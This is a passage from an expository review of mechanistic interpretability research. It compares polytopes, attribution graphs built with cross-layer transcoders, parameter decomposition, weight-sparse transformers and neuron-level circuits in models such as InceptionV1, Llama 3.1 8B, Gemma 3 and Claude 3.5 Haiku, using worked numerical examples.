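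When Liu and colleagues recovered the features with sparse autoencoders, the simulated networks' scores rose again. They saw a similar rise in most comparisons of DINO and CLIP, two kinds of image model. That evidence is weaker because they trained the dictionaries partly to predict one model's activations from the other's, which may have raised the scores for reasons unrelated to superposition. Feature directions in real networks may also be more alike than random directions. Liu and colleagues mention that some visual tuning is much the same across individuals and species.

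### Regions as units

The finding that rescaling a layer of InceptionV1 can change its meaning comes from Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*. When they scaled up the activations for a photograph of a cougar, for instance, the network classified it as a cheetah. A later layer with two neurons shows how this can happen:

neuron 1 = ReLU(h − 2)

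neuron 2 = ReLU(h)

If h is 1, the activations are 0 and 1. If h is 4, they are 2 and 4, so the activation vector points in a different direction. Neuron 1 switches on at h = 2, which changes how the layer's output depends on its input.

In a larger network of this kind, each neuron's switching point forms a boundary, and these boundaries divide activation space into flat-sided regions called polytopes. Within a region, the same neurons are on, so the whole network reduces to a weighted sum plus a constant. Black and colleagues proposed groups of neighbouring regions as the units of meaning. They label each region with a string of ones and zeros showing which neurons are on.

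This describes a ReLU network exactly, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. It also had mixed success in their tests. When they grouped states with similar strings, most groups had one recognisable meaning. Boundaries were slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class, and the difference grew in later layers. They had also expected the classification to change mainly where boundaries were dense, but as they scaled activations up, it often changed where boundaries were sparse. Many of the directions they examined kept a single meaning across regions. They were unsure whether regions were worth the extra complexity, and their results give no strong reason to abandon directions.

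In *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability*, Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) instead define regions by content. They average the activity that a recurring word or pattern produces and treat states close to that average as one unit. Pushing a language model into such a state could activate the matching concept, and pushing it out could suppress the concept.

### Shape and mechanism

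Someone who prefers circuits could object that geometry describes the state of a layer without explaining how the network reached that state or what it does next. For example, Gupta and colleagues point to work by Sheridan Feucht and others, who found that Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about adding months by ordinary base-10 addition, using circles that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. A circle of twelve months would suggest instead that the model adds four months by rotating a third of the way round. The finding is compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues if the model takes the starting month from the twelve-month circle and does the addition elsewhere.

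Goodfire replies that computation takes in and produces representations, so we need to understand the representations as well as the computation. It would be hard to work out how a laptop sorts a list without knowing what bits are. The line-break study supports this, because the twist in the attention heads doesn't make sense unless we know about the two curves.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) offer a more demanding test in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. They reasoned that if a geometric description captures what a model needs for a task, correcting the geometry should improve the model's answers. Llama 3.1 8B answered 36.3 percent of their month questions correctly, and ordinary training on the right answers raised this to 71.9 percent. They trained another copy only to move its internal states for the starting month and the number of months to add closer to evenly spaced points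 on the base-10 circles. It reached 73.3 percent without any reward for correct answers. The same approach cut the model's average error in placing line breaks from 13.5 characters to 7.3, though ordinary training cut it to 4.6.

This is the best reply to the objection so far, because training a mere by-product of the computation would be unlikely to improve accuracy. However, when the researchers copied just the improved circles into the original model, accuracy rose only from 36.3 to 37.3 percent. They recovered most of the improvement by copying the 16 directions in which the trained and original models differed most, so training on the circles had also changed something outside them that the model needed.

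## What does a circuit explain in an artificial network?

To explain how Llama 3.1 8B adds four months to a starting month, researchers have to describe a circuit by following the connections into and out of the model's circular representation of the months. They can read the strength of every connection in an artificial network exactly, but they still have to decide what units the connections join.

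### The car detector

The car neuron in InceptionV1 gets its input from detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies in earlier layers. Each connection is a small grid of weights, with one weight for each position in the neuron's patch of the image. Olah and colleagues could therefore read off where in the patch each part excites the neuron. Here is a version with invented weights and only two positions:

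| Detector | Weight in upper half | Weight in lower half |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | 2 | −1 |
| Car body | 1 | 1 |
| Wheels | −1 | 2 |

An upright car has windows in the upper half and wheels in the lower half, so the total is 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. An upside-down car gives −1 + 1 − 1 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. Someone who knew only that the neuron responds to cars couldn't have predicted that it doesn't respond to upside-down ones. The weights also let us predict what an edit would do. If the two columns were swapped, the neuron would respond only to upside-down cars. Olah and colleagues think such predictions make claims about circuits easy to test.

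InceptionV1 also has neurons that respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. The weights show two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, which inhibit each other over several layers before a later neuron combines them. That neuron's tuning might look much the same if it simply responded to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

The same weights can give different circuits, depending on whether the nodes are neurons or directions. Suppose the car neuron connects to two dog neurons in the next layer, with weights of 0.6 and 0.8. If the nodes are neurons, the circuit has two connections from "car" to "dog". If the direction (0.6, 0.8) is a node instead, the circuit has one connection from "car" to "car", with a strength of 0.6² + 0.8² = 1.

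Some researchers also use much larger nodes. For example, Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, allow a circuit to contain whole attention layers.

### Building an attribution graph

Many researchers who study large language models use dictionary features as the nodes of a circuit. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to connect these features into an attribution graph, which traces how a model reached its output on one prompt.

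Language models of this kind alternate between layers of attention heads and MLP layers, which are ordinary layers of neurons. Every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and later layers take their input from it.

The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the MLP layers. Each of its units, called features, takes its input at one layer, as in an ordinary transcoder, but can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The researchers then substitute the transcoder for the MLP layers to get a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement model with a 10-million-feature transcoder had the same most likely next token as the original in about half of the tests. The tests left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80 percent confidence.

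Since half is not enough to explain a particular answer, they correct the replacement model for the prompt under study. At each layer, they add back whatever the transcoder missed as a fixed quantity called an error node. They also freeze the attention patterns, so that each token draws on the same earlier tokens as in the original run, and they freeze a scaling step in the same way. These corrections guarantee that the model's output matches the original's exactly, so the match isn't evidence that the two work alike.

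With these quantities fixed, one feature affects another in a simple way:

contribution = activation of the source × weight from source to target

The total input to a feature is the sum of such contributions, and the feature becomes active if the total passes its threshold.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. The researchers score each node by its influence on the output along all paths and discard the weakest nodes. The remaining nodes, typically a tenth of the original number, explain about 20 percent less of the behaviour. The researchers then manually group features with similar roles, so three features for the word "digital" might become one box in the final diagram.

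### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It could do this by finding the state and then its capital, or by recalling a memorised association between Dallas and Austin.

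The graph contained both routes. Dallas features excited Texas features, which joined with features for naming a capital to excite features for saying "Austin". There were also direct connections from Dallas to Austin. With invented numbers, the input to a "say Austin" feature might look like this:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Say a capital | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
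| Dallas | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Error node | | | 1 |

The total is 6, and the Texas feature contributes half of it. If a researcher changes that feature's activation to −2, its contribution becomes −3 and the total falls to 0. The graph therefore predicts that "say Austin" will become inactive.

Lindsey and colleagues made changes of this kind in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capital of another state. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave an answer that wasn't a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

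The swap is good evidence that the model uses a representation of the state on the way to its answer. Some of the other tests are weaker. The way the researchers intervene, with attention frozen, makes it almost certain that suppressing a feature will affect the features it connects to directly. Ameisen and colleagues point out that only effects further along the chain really test the graph. Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the model's answer. The experiments also concern only one question about one city, so they don't show how much the direct route from Dallas contributes in general.

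### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their published cases existence proofs and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One reason is that tracing stops at an error node, which affects other nodes but has no inputs of its own. In one case a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capital letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't find out what had led to the refusal.

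Freezing attention causes a different problem. Suppose a passage mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally" because an attention head finds the token that followed "Aunt" the first time. The attribution graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model drew on that word, which is what needs explaining. Similarly, when a multiple-choice question asks what year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the label of the correct option without showing how the model identified 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later described a way to explain attention patterns by pairs of interacting features and to add these to the graphs.

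The graphs also show only active features, though a circuit can work by keeping a feature inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default until a familiar name suppresses them. The graph for a question about Michael Jordan therefore doesn't show these features. The researchers found them by comparing this question with one about "Michael Batkin", an invented name.

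Even when a graph looks complete, the original model may work differently from what the graph shows. Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was fairly high, at 0.72. But when they disturbed the corrected replacement model and the original in the same way, the responses were similar one layer later and then diverged over the following layers.

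The dictionary can also change the shape of the circuit. On a prompt that pairs Copenhagen with Denmark, ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, gave a path of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features in the first layer. This circuit is much easier to read, but the seven-step version also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other. If the original model does this too, the simpler circuit is an inaccurate account of how it works.

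### A replication on a known mechanism

For most prompts, nobody knows the true mechanism, so researchers can't check a graph against it. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used a task that Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had partly explained in 2023. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small has to complete the second year with one later than 1711. Hanna, Liu and Variengien found neurons that together suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it.

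Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features and built an attribution graph for the 1711 prompt. They varied the starting year and calculated which final years each influential feature promoted. Many features were relevant, and several were active just before larger numbers in ordinary text. But the highest-ranked feature for the answer "18" mainly promoted years above 60, whatever the starting year, so it would favour 1762 even for a war that began in 1790. Another feature had an effect only when the starting year was 1711. A third promoted small numbers, which is the opposite of what the task requires.

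One feature promoted even-numbered years after odd-numbered ones. In ordinary text, it was active just before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons", so Goodfire suggests it represents opposition in general. Nothing in the earlier account of the task clearly corresponds to this feature.

The features gave a messier explanation than the neurons had. This may be partly because Goodfire selected the features using one prompt, while Hanna and colleagues had combined results from many. Goodfire also measured each feature's effect in isolation, though several features may produce the right behaviour together. The replication therefore doesn't show that the transcoder misrepresents the mechanism, but it is evidence against assuming that a circuit will be clearer if its nodes are dictionary features.

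### One prompt or the whole network?

An attribution graph describes a single run of the model. A different prompt changes the attention patterns and therefore some of the connections, and it can also change the nodes. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", but found no feature active on all of them. A box labelled "say during" would therefore contain different features on different prompts.

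A feature can also have different roles in different prompts. One of the Texas features in the Dallas graph responds to law and government in Texas. Only the Texas part matters for finding Austin, but the legal part might be essential in a question about courts.

To describe the network rather than a single run, researchers need connections that hold for every prompt. A cross-layer transcoder provides some, each given by the overlap between the direction one feature adds to the residual stream and the direction that activates another. But interference also produces connections between unrelated features. Many of the strongest connections in the 18-layer model join features that were never active together in a large sample of text, and these connections probably never affect the output.

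Ameisen and colleagues tried multiplying each weight by the source's average activation when the target is active. A weight of 5 from a source that is never active with the target then counts as 0, while a weight of 0.5 from a source whose average is 4 counts as 2. The resulting lists of connections were easier to understand. But a feature that always silences another is never active alongside it, so this correction would remove the connections that inhibit most effectively.

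They had more success when they looked only at addition. For 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Between the input and the answer, some features act like entries in a table, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, which is still about the right size. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, so the digits don't always follow a neat pattern.

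We might wonder why the model needs these table entries, when a feature could respond directly to every pair with the right sum. The reason is that each feature adds up the contributions of the two numbers before applying its threshold. For any such feature,

input(1 + 4) + input(2 + 3) = input(1 + 3) + input(2 + 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both inputs on the left are above the threshold, so at least one input on the right must be as well. The feature would then be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't add up to 5. A correct detector for sums of 5 needs an intermediate step.

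This argument doesn't depend on any particular prompt. Across all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, the connections among the relevant features formed a more general version of the graph for 36 + 59. Lindsey and colleagues also found some of the same features active in texts that require addition but don't look like arithmetic. So the circuit here seems to be part of the network, though researchers have examined it mostly through the transcoder.

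The best examples of circuits that don't depend on a prompt still come from image networks, such as the hand-built copy of InceptionV1's curve detectors. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that the hand-built neurons roughly matched the trained ones across curve sizes and orientations. Ameisen and colleagues say that circuit research should aim for understandable units with connections that are valid everywhere, and that their own attribution graphs fall short because they are valid only locally.

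### Splitting the weights

The methods so far find units in a network's activations, then look for the connections between them. Parameter decomposition starts from the connections. In January 2025 Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq, Lee Sharkey and their colleagues proposed writing a network's weights as a sum of components:

W = W₁ + W₂ + …

The components have to add up to the original weights, and each should be as simple as possible. Training also favours decompositions in which the network needs only a few components for any one input.

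Suppose a layer has inputs a and b and two outputs:

output 1 = 2a + b

output 2 = a + 2b

Suppose also that b is always either equal to a or its exact opposite. The layer's four weights then split into two useful components:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Result for (1, 1) | Result for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 2a + b | a + 2b | 3, 3 | 1, −1 |
| Component 1 | 1.5a + 1.5b | 1.5a + 1.5b | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
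| Component 2 | 0.5a − 0.5b | −0.5a + 0.5b | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |

Every input uses all four weights but only one component. Looking at individual weights would not reveal that the layer does two separate jobs, just as looking at individual neurons did not reveal wheels and windows in the rotated layer.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey published an improved method in June 2025. It splits each table of weights into many pieces of this simple kind and learns to predict how much each piece matters for each input. During training, it shrinks the unimportant pieces by random amounts and requires the network's output to stay nearly the same. The method therefore uses ablation to find its units, whereas a transcoder's units are tested by ablation only after they have been found.

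The pieces also add up to the network's own weights, so there is no replacement model that might work differently. In principle, the method can split attention layers too, since they also have weights. But requiring that few pieces be active may create its own distortions, as the sparsity penalty did for the blue square. The 2025 experiments mainly recovered known mechanisms from toy networks, and Ameisen and colleagues said the approach had shown initial success at small scale. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) still treats finding an understandable way to divide the weights of ordinary models as future work.

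### Networks with few connections

Researchers can also train a network so that its circuits are small. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had very few connections.

They then chose simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while preserving its ability to do the task. The circuits that remained were on average about 16 times smaller than circuits found the same way in dense models (ordinary models with few or no zero weights) that predicted text about equally well. When Gao and colleagues instead removed only the circuit, performance on the task became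 much worse, so the model had no good substitute for it.

The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. One neuron is active on any quotation mark, and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's signal to the position where the quotation has to close. The nodes are the model's own neurons and attention channels, so finding them didn't require training a dictionary.

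A sparser model predicts text less well than a denser model of the same size. A larger model can make up the difference, but Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so nobody is likely to train a leading chatbot this way. The researchers also had trouble keeping circuits understandable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

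To explain an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. The training requires models that combine sparse and dense layers to predict text well. The results are preliminary, and the method has the same problem as a replacement model, because layers that can substitute for each other may still compute their outputs in different ways.

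*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that researchers could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models individually, far more than in dense models such as Pythia-70M. But the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute something different to each. The task that Gao and colleagues chose therefore determines which weights belong to the quotation-mark circuit, and some of those weights may have other functions when the model is writing something else.

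## Can artificial neurons be read directly after all?

Leo Gao and his colleagues found circuits made of a model's own neurons, but only after training models in which nearly every weight was zero. Few researchers expected single neurons to be much use in an ordinary language model, partly because of a 2023 experiment at OpenAI. GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and the researchers scored each explanation by how well a model could use it to predict the neuron's activations. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 percent.

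This was a strict test. In *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, people looked at what activated a neuron and tried to quickly form a clear hypothesis. They succeeded for 35 percent of the neurons in ordinary models. (A different nonlinear function raised this to 60 percent, though it may have made other features harder to find.) This doesn't conflict with the stricter test's result, because a rough idea of what a neuron responds to can be right and still predict its activations badly. But neither result is much evidence on whether dictionary features are better, because that comparison requires giving neurons and features the same test.

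### Circuits made of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a 2026 conference paper by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that circuits made of neurons don't need many more nodes than circuits made of dictionary features to reproduce the same behaviour. If neurons were arbitrary mixtures of features, the neuron circuits should have needed many more. The paper used relevance patching to estimate how much each neuron contributes to an answer. According to a summary in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026), the neuron circuits for subject–verb agreement were about as small and as faithful as those built from sparse autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues also found groups of neurons for the intermediate steps of harder tasks, including multi-step reasoning questions.

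A small circuit can still contain polysemantic neurons. Suppose a neuron responds to both plural nouns and chemistry. It belongs in the circuit for choosing between "is" and "are", and its response to chemistry doesn't interfere there because few of the test sentences mention chemistry. So researchers may not need a dictionary to find a short list of neurons for one task, but they could misunderstand those neurons if they looked only at that task.

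*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) cites a second result, from a 2025 study by Ye and colleagues, who kept only the strongly active neurons and treated them as if they were the units of a sparse autoencoder. These neurons could match learned dictionaries on standard benchmarks designed for dictionaries. Shabalin and Piotrowski, who did their work with Anthropic, then asked what a transcoder adds to the neurons a model already has.

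### Using the neurons as a transcoder

Many recent language models have gated neurons. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, g and u, and multiplies them after putting one through a nonlinear function σ:

activation = σ(g) × u

The function leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and maps large negative numbers to almost zero. If g is 3, the activation is close to 6 when u is 2 and close to −6 when u is −2. The neuron can therefore be strongly active in two ways, which researchers call its poles. The positive pole responds most when g + u is large and the negative pole when g − u is large, so roughly one direction in activation space activates each pole.

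Shabalin and Piotrowski counted the two poles as separate units. For each token, they kept about 50 of the strongest units and set the others to zero. The result has the same form as a transcoder, except that every unit's directions come from the model's own weights.

They first substituted the reduced layer for the original one in Google's Gemma 3 4B. The reduced layer's output was farther from the original layer's than a constant guess would have been. They then trained a single linear map to correct the output, and compared the model's next-word predictions with the original model's using KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. (Zero means no change. If a model is certain of the next word and a change halves that word's probability, the KL divergence is 0.69.) With the correction, the neurons gave a lower KL divergence than transcoders did,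 although they reproduced the layer's output less accurately.

Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what a transcoder learns is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. This is plausible, but the comparison may favour the neurons. The linear map was trained partly to reduce KL divergence, while transcoders are usually trained only for accurate reconstruction and sparsity. In their attribution graphs, the neurons also did worse than one family of transcoders, though not worse than another.

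They then compared how easy the units were to interpret, using an automated test that scores a unit by how distinguishable its activating examples are. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the test used only each unit's strongest activations, but noticeably worse when it used examples from the whole range of activation. A neuron's weaker activations often formed several clusters, each of which made sense on its own. Many neurons in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks likewise had one main feature and several minor ones.

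The strong activations may matter more because they change the layer's output more. But weak activations are more common, and dozens of them could add up. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested only the strong ones as replacements for the layer and left open what the weak ones contribute.

### Word pairs

Across the 113 yes-or-no tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues had used to test sparse autoencoders, neurons did at least as well as all eight transcoders. The tasks on which transcoders did better consistently involved detecting a particular pair of words, so Shabalin and Piotrowski made a larger test from 1,500 common word pairs.

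For each pair, the researchers picked the neuron that best separated texts with the pair from texts without it. Given one random text of each kind, the neuron was more active on the one with the pair 98.8 percent of the time on average, so by this measure neurons did well here too. But the text that activated the neuron most almost never contained the pair. For transcoder features, the most activating text contained the pair for 75.6 percent of the pairs.

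A researcher could use a neuron for cooking, for example, to separate texts that mention "olive oil" from most others, even though the neuron does not represent the phrase. The same thing may have happened in the 113 tasks, which makes the neurons' good results there weaker evidence of what they represent.

Transcoders therefore have units for specific phrases that neurons lack, but the model itself may not have such units. A transcoder can have hundreds of thousands of features, so it can have one for a common phrase even if the model handles that phrase by combining more general neurons. Having more neurons seems to make phrase-specific neurons more common. In a mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4, which has many more neurons than an ordinary model, the best neuron actually responded to the pair in 20.1 percent of cases.

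### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared attribution graphs made from neurons with graphs made from transcoders and noticed that the same nodes kept appearing in both. To count these nodes, they called a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if the direction that activates it and the direction it adds to the output both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, the standard that Paulo and Belrose used to match units between dictionaries. In most of the transcoders, the neuron features formed a distinct cluster, so the cutoff was not arbitrary.

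They examined 13 public transcoders for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Neuron features were usually a small part of the dictionary but were active more than ten times as often as other features. In late layers, they accounted for roughly half or more of all feature activations. In the Gemma 3 family, the late-layer share rose from 57.9 percent in the smallest model to 82.8 percent in the largest. The share in early layers was often near zero.

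Neuron features are imperfect copies of their neurons. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron, and only on inputs that also activated the neuron. This could explain why transcoder features can score better on interpretability than neurons, even when many of them point in nearly the same directions. A neuron's weaker activations are the hardest to interpret, so a feature that excludes them can score higher.

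The results also bear on Paulo and Belrose's finding that dictionaries trained from different random starting weights share fewer than half of their units. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders at five sizes on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B and counted the features that appeared in both transcoders of a pair. The percentages in the last column are calculated from their rounded counts.

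| Features in each transcoder | Features found in both | Neuron features among these | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 48% |

Only about 22,000 features reappeared in a transcoder with a million features, which is close to the layer's 20,480 units if each neuron counts twice. Making the dictionary 32 times larger little more than doubled the number of stable features. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that bigger dictionaries will list the network's own features.

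But the last column also counts against a stronger claim in the paper's abstract, that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the layer. In the largest transcoders, about 11,500 of the recurring features were not neuron features. Some could be stable combinations of several neurons, and they deserve as much attention as neuron features. Neuron features also made up only 13 to 25 percent of activations in these transcoders, so the figures for the 13 public transcoders depend partly on their training.

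Another test compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the original layer, which record how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The two Jacobians had a similarity of about 0.3. Neuron features alone gave the same figure, while all the other features together gave about 0.05. A similarity of 0.3 is low, so the transcoder produces roughly the right output without responding to changes as the layer does. The test covers only very small changes, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not check whether larger interventions would give the same result.

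Many of the other features had hardly changed in training. In one type of transcoder, their directions kept a median similarity of 0.48 with their random starting directions, while those of neuron features kept almost none. In another type, most active features moved a long way whether or not they matched neurons. When the researchers started the transcoder's features at the neurons' directions instead of at random, 92 percent still had a similarity above 0.5 with a neuron after training, compared with 11 percent from a random start, and the reconstruction was about as good. Evidently, neither dictionary scores much better than the other on the training objective.

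Shabalin and Piotrowski then re-examined mechanisms that other researchers had described in terms of features or curves. Gemma 3 4B has character-counting features like those in the line-break study, and seven of the eight clearest each followed the activity of a single neuron. For addition in Llama 3.1 8B, Sheridan Feucht and others had traced the base-10 circles to 28 neurons in one layer. The corresponding neuron features in a transcoder had most of the causal effect, and removing their contributions cut the model's accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 percent.

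A third case favoured the transcoder. When Gemma had to translate the Russian word for "red", three neurons were active, but none was specific to the colour. The transcoder had features that combined two to four neurons and responded only to red. So some polysemantic neurons seem to need a dictionary to be interpreted, even in a layer where many others don't.

### Six neurons for one word

All the studies so far started with a task or a dictionary that somebody had chosen. Shilov and colleagues instead looked for groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B without deciding in advance what the groups should do. They ran the model on ten million prompts, mostly web pages, encyclopedia articles and mathematical text, and scored each neuron by its estimated influence on the most likely next token:

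score = size of (activation × change in log probability per unit of activation)

If a neuron's activation is 2 and each unit of activation adds 0.3 to a token's log probability, the neuron's score is 0.6. Removing that neuron should cut the token's probability to about 55 percent of its former value. For each prompt, they kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.

They then connected neurons that appeared on the list together more often than chance would predict. Suppose two neurons are each on the list for 1 percent of a million prompts. If they were unrelated, they would appear together on about 100 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 10. If they appear together on 500, the count is 40 standard deviations above chance. The researchers kept connections between neurons whose count was at least eight standard deviations above chance, and an algorithm divided the resulting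 network into groups of up to 128 neurons.

Each group had to pass three tests on new prompts. Removing the group had to change the model's prediction substantially, with a KL divergence of at least 0.7. Keeping the group and removing the other neurons in the same layers had to leave the prediction nearly unchanged, with a divergence of no more than 0.2. Finally, removing all the neurons in those layers had to change the prediction substantially, since otherwise almost any group would pass the second test. The last two tests left a few "always on" neurons in place, because they were influential on more than a fifth of all prompts.

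One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Given "Diagnostic services play an", the model's first choice is "essential", but without the six neurons it is "crucial". Shilov and colleagues tested the group on 8,000 prompts that ended in "an", chosen without regard to whether the group had any effect on them.

| Neurons removed from the six layers | Median KL divergence |
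|---|---|
| The six neurons | 4.99 |
| All except four always-on neurons | 3.15 |
| All except the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 |

The six layers contain 86,016 neurons, so the model needed only about one in 8,600 of them for this choice. Removing six neurons at random made almost no difference. The six neurons aren't the whole mechanism, because the rest of the model, including its attention heads and other layers, was left intact. But few explanations based on dictionary features have passed such a strict test in the original model.

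The team also removed every possible combination of the neurons on 100 prompts where the group had passed. With any one neuron missing, the average KL divergence stayed between 0.06 and 0.07. The most influential neuron could preserve much of the prediction by itself, but the other five also preserved it without that neuron. Someone who ablated only one neuron at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. Here the natural unit is the group of six, which Shilov and colleagues compare to redundant voting. Other groups are more fragile. In one that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

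The method found thousands of groups, but they explain only a small part of what the model does. On 10.3 percent of new prompts, at least one group passed all three tests for at least one layer, though most layers may still be unexplained on those prompts. The figure was 8.7 percent for four or more layers and 3.3 percent for twelve or more. Shuffled groups reached about 3 percent by the loosest standard, so chance may account for some of the 10.3 percent.

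A language model sorted some of the groups by what they appeared to do. About 42 percent completed common phrases such as "each other", and another 20 percent made particular words less likely. Only 3.7 percent retrieved information or did calculations. Shilov and colleagues suggest that a network may reserve neurons for frequent tasks that require an exact answer. They did not test this, and their method also finds frequent tasks more easily.

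Small groups may well explain a larger share of behaviour than this. The method examines only the last token of each prompt, so it misses neurons that act on earlier tokens. It also puts each neuron in one group at a time, which is a poor fit for neurons with several roles. The researchers partly made up for this by pooling results from six levels of detail. But the low coverage is hard to reconcile with any claim that researchers can already explain most of a model's predictions with a few neurons.

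### The cat-and-car neuron

The most optimistic case for neurons comes from Nick Cammarata, who helped make the case against them. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, which described a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual reading, that cats and cars share no underlying feature and happened to end up on the same neuron. Cammarata argued that this reading was wrong in his essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", published on 15 October 2026.

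He now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and so does the front of a car seen from an angle. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

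The study of random directions by Bolukbasi and colleagues suggests that people can find a theme in almost any set of pictures, so it isn't enough that "V shape" fits the original examples. The flames and the pool tables are better evidence because they are neither cats nor cars. The dobermann helps too, since a neuron for animal faces ought to respond to it. Cat legs are harder to explain this way. The incoming weights could help settle the question, as they did for curve detectors. Cammarata is probably right if the neuron gets its input from edges that form a V, but the older reading looks better if it gets separate inputs from cat detectors and car detectors.

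Cammarata says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that detect a pose or shape shared by cars, dogs and other objects. The best early evidence for superposition was a car signal that Olah and colleagues found spread over dog neurons. If Cammarata is right, those neurons might instead represent shapes that dogs and cars share, and the network could still tell the two apart by which combination of shapes was present. The experiments on toy networks would still show that superposition can occur, but it would be less clear that superposition explains the polysemantic neurons in real models.

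### Recursive generalization

Some neurons respond to things that share no visible property. Cammarata proposes that these arise through "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one pattern during training and then branches out to related ones. His example, quoted in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, is a language neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", later also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the first and last patterns would think the combination arbitrary.

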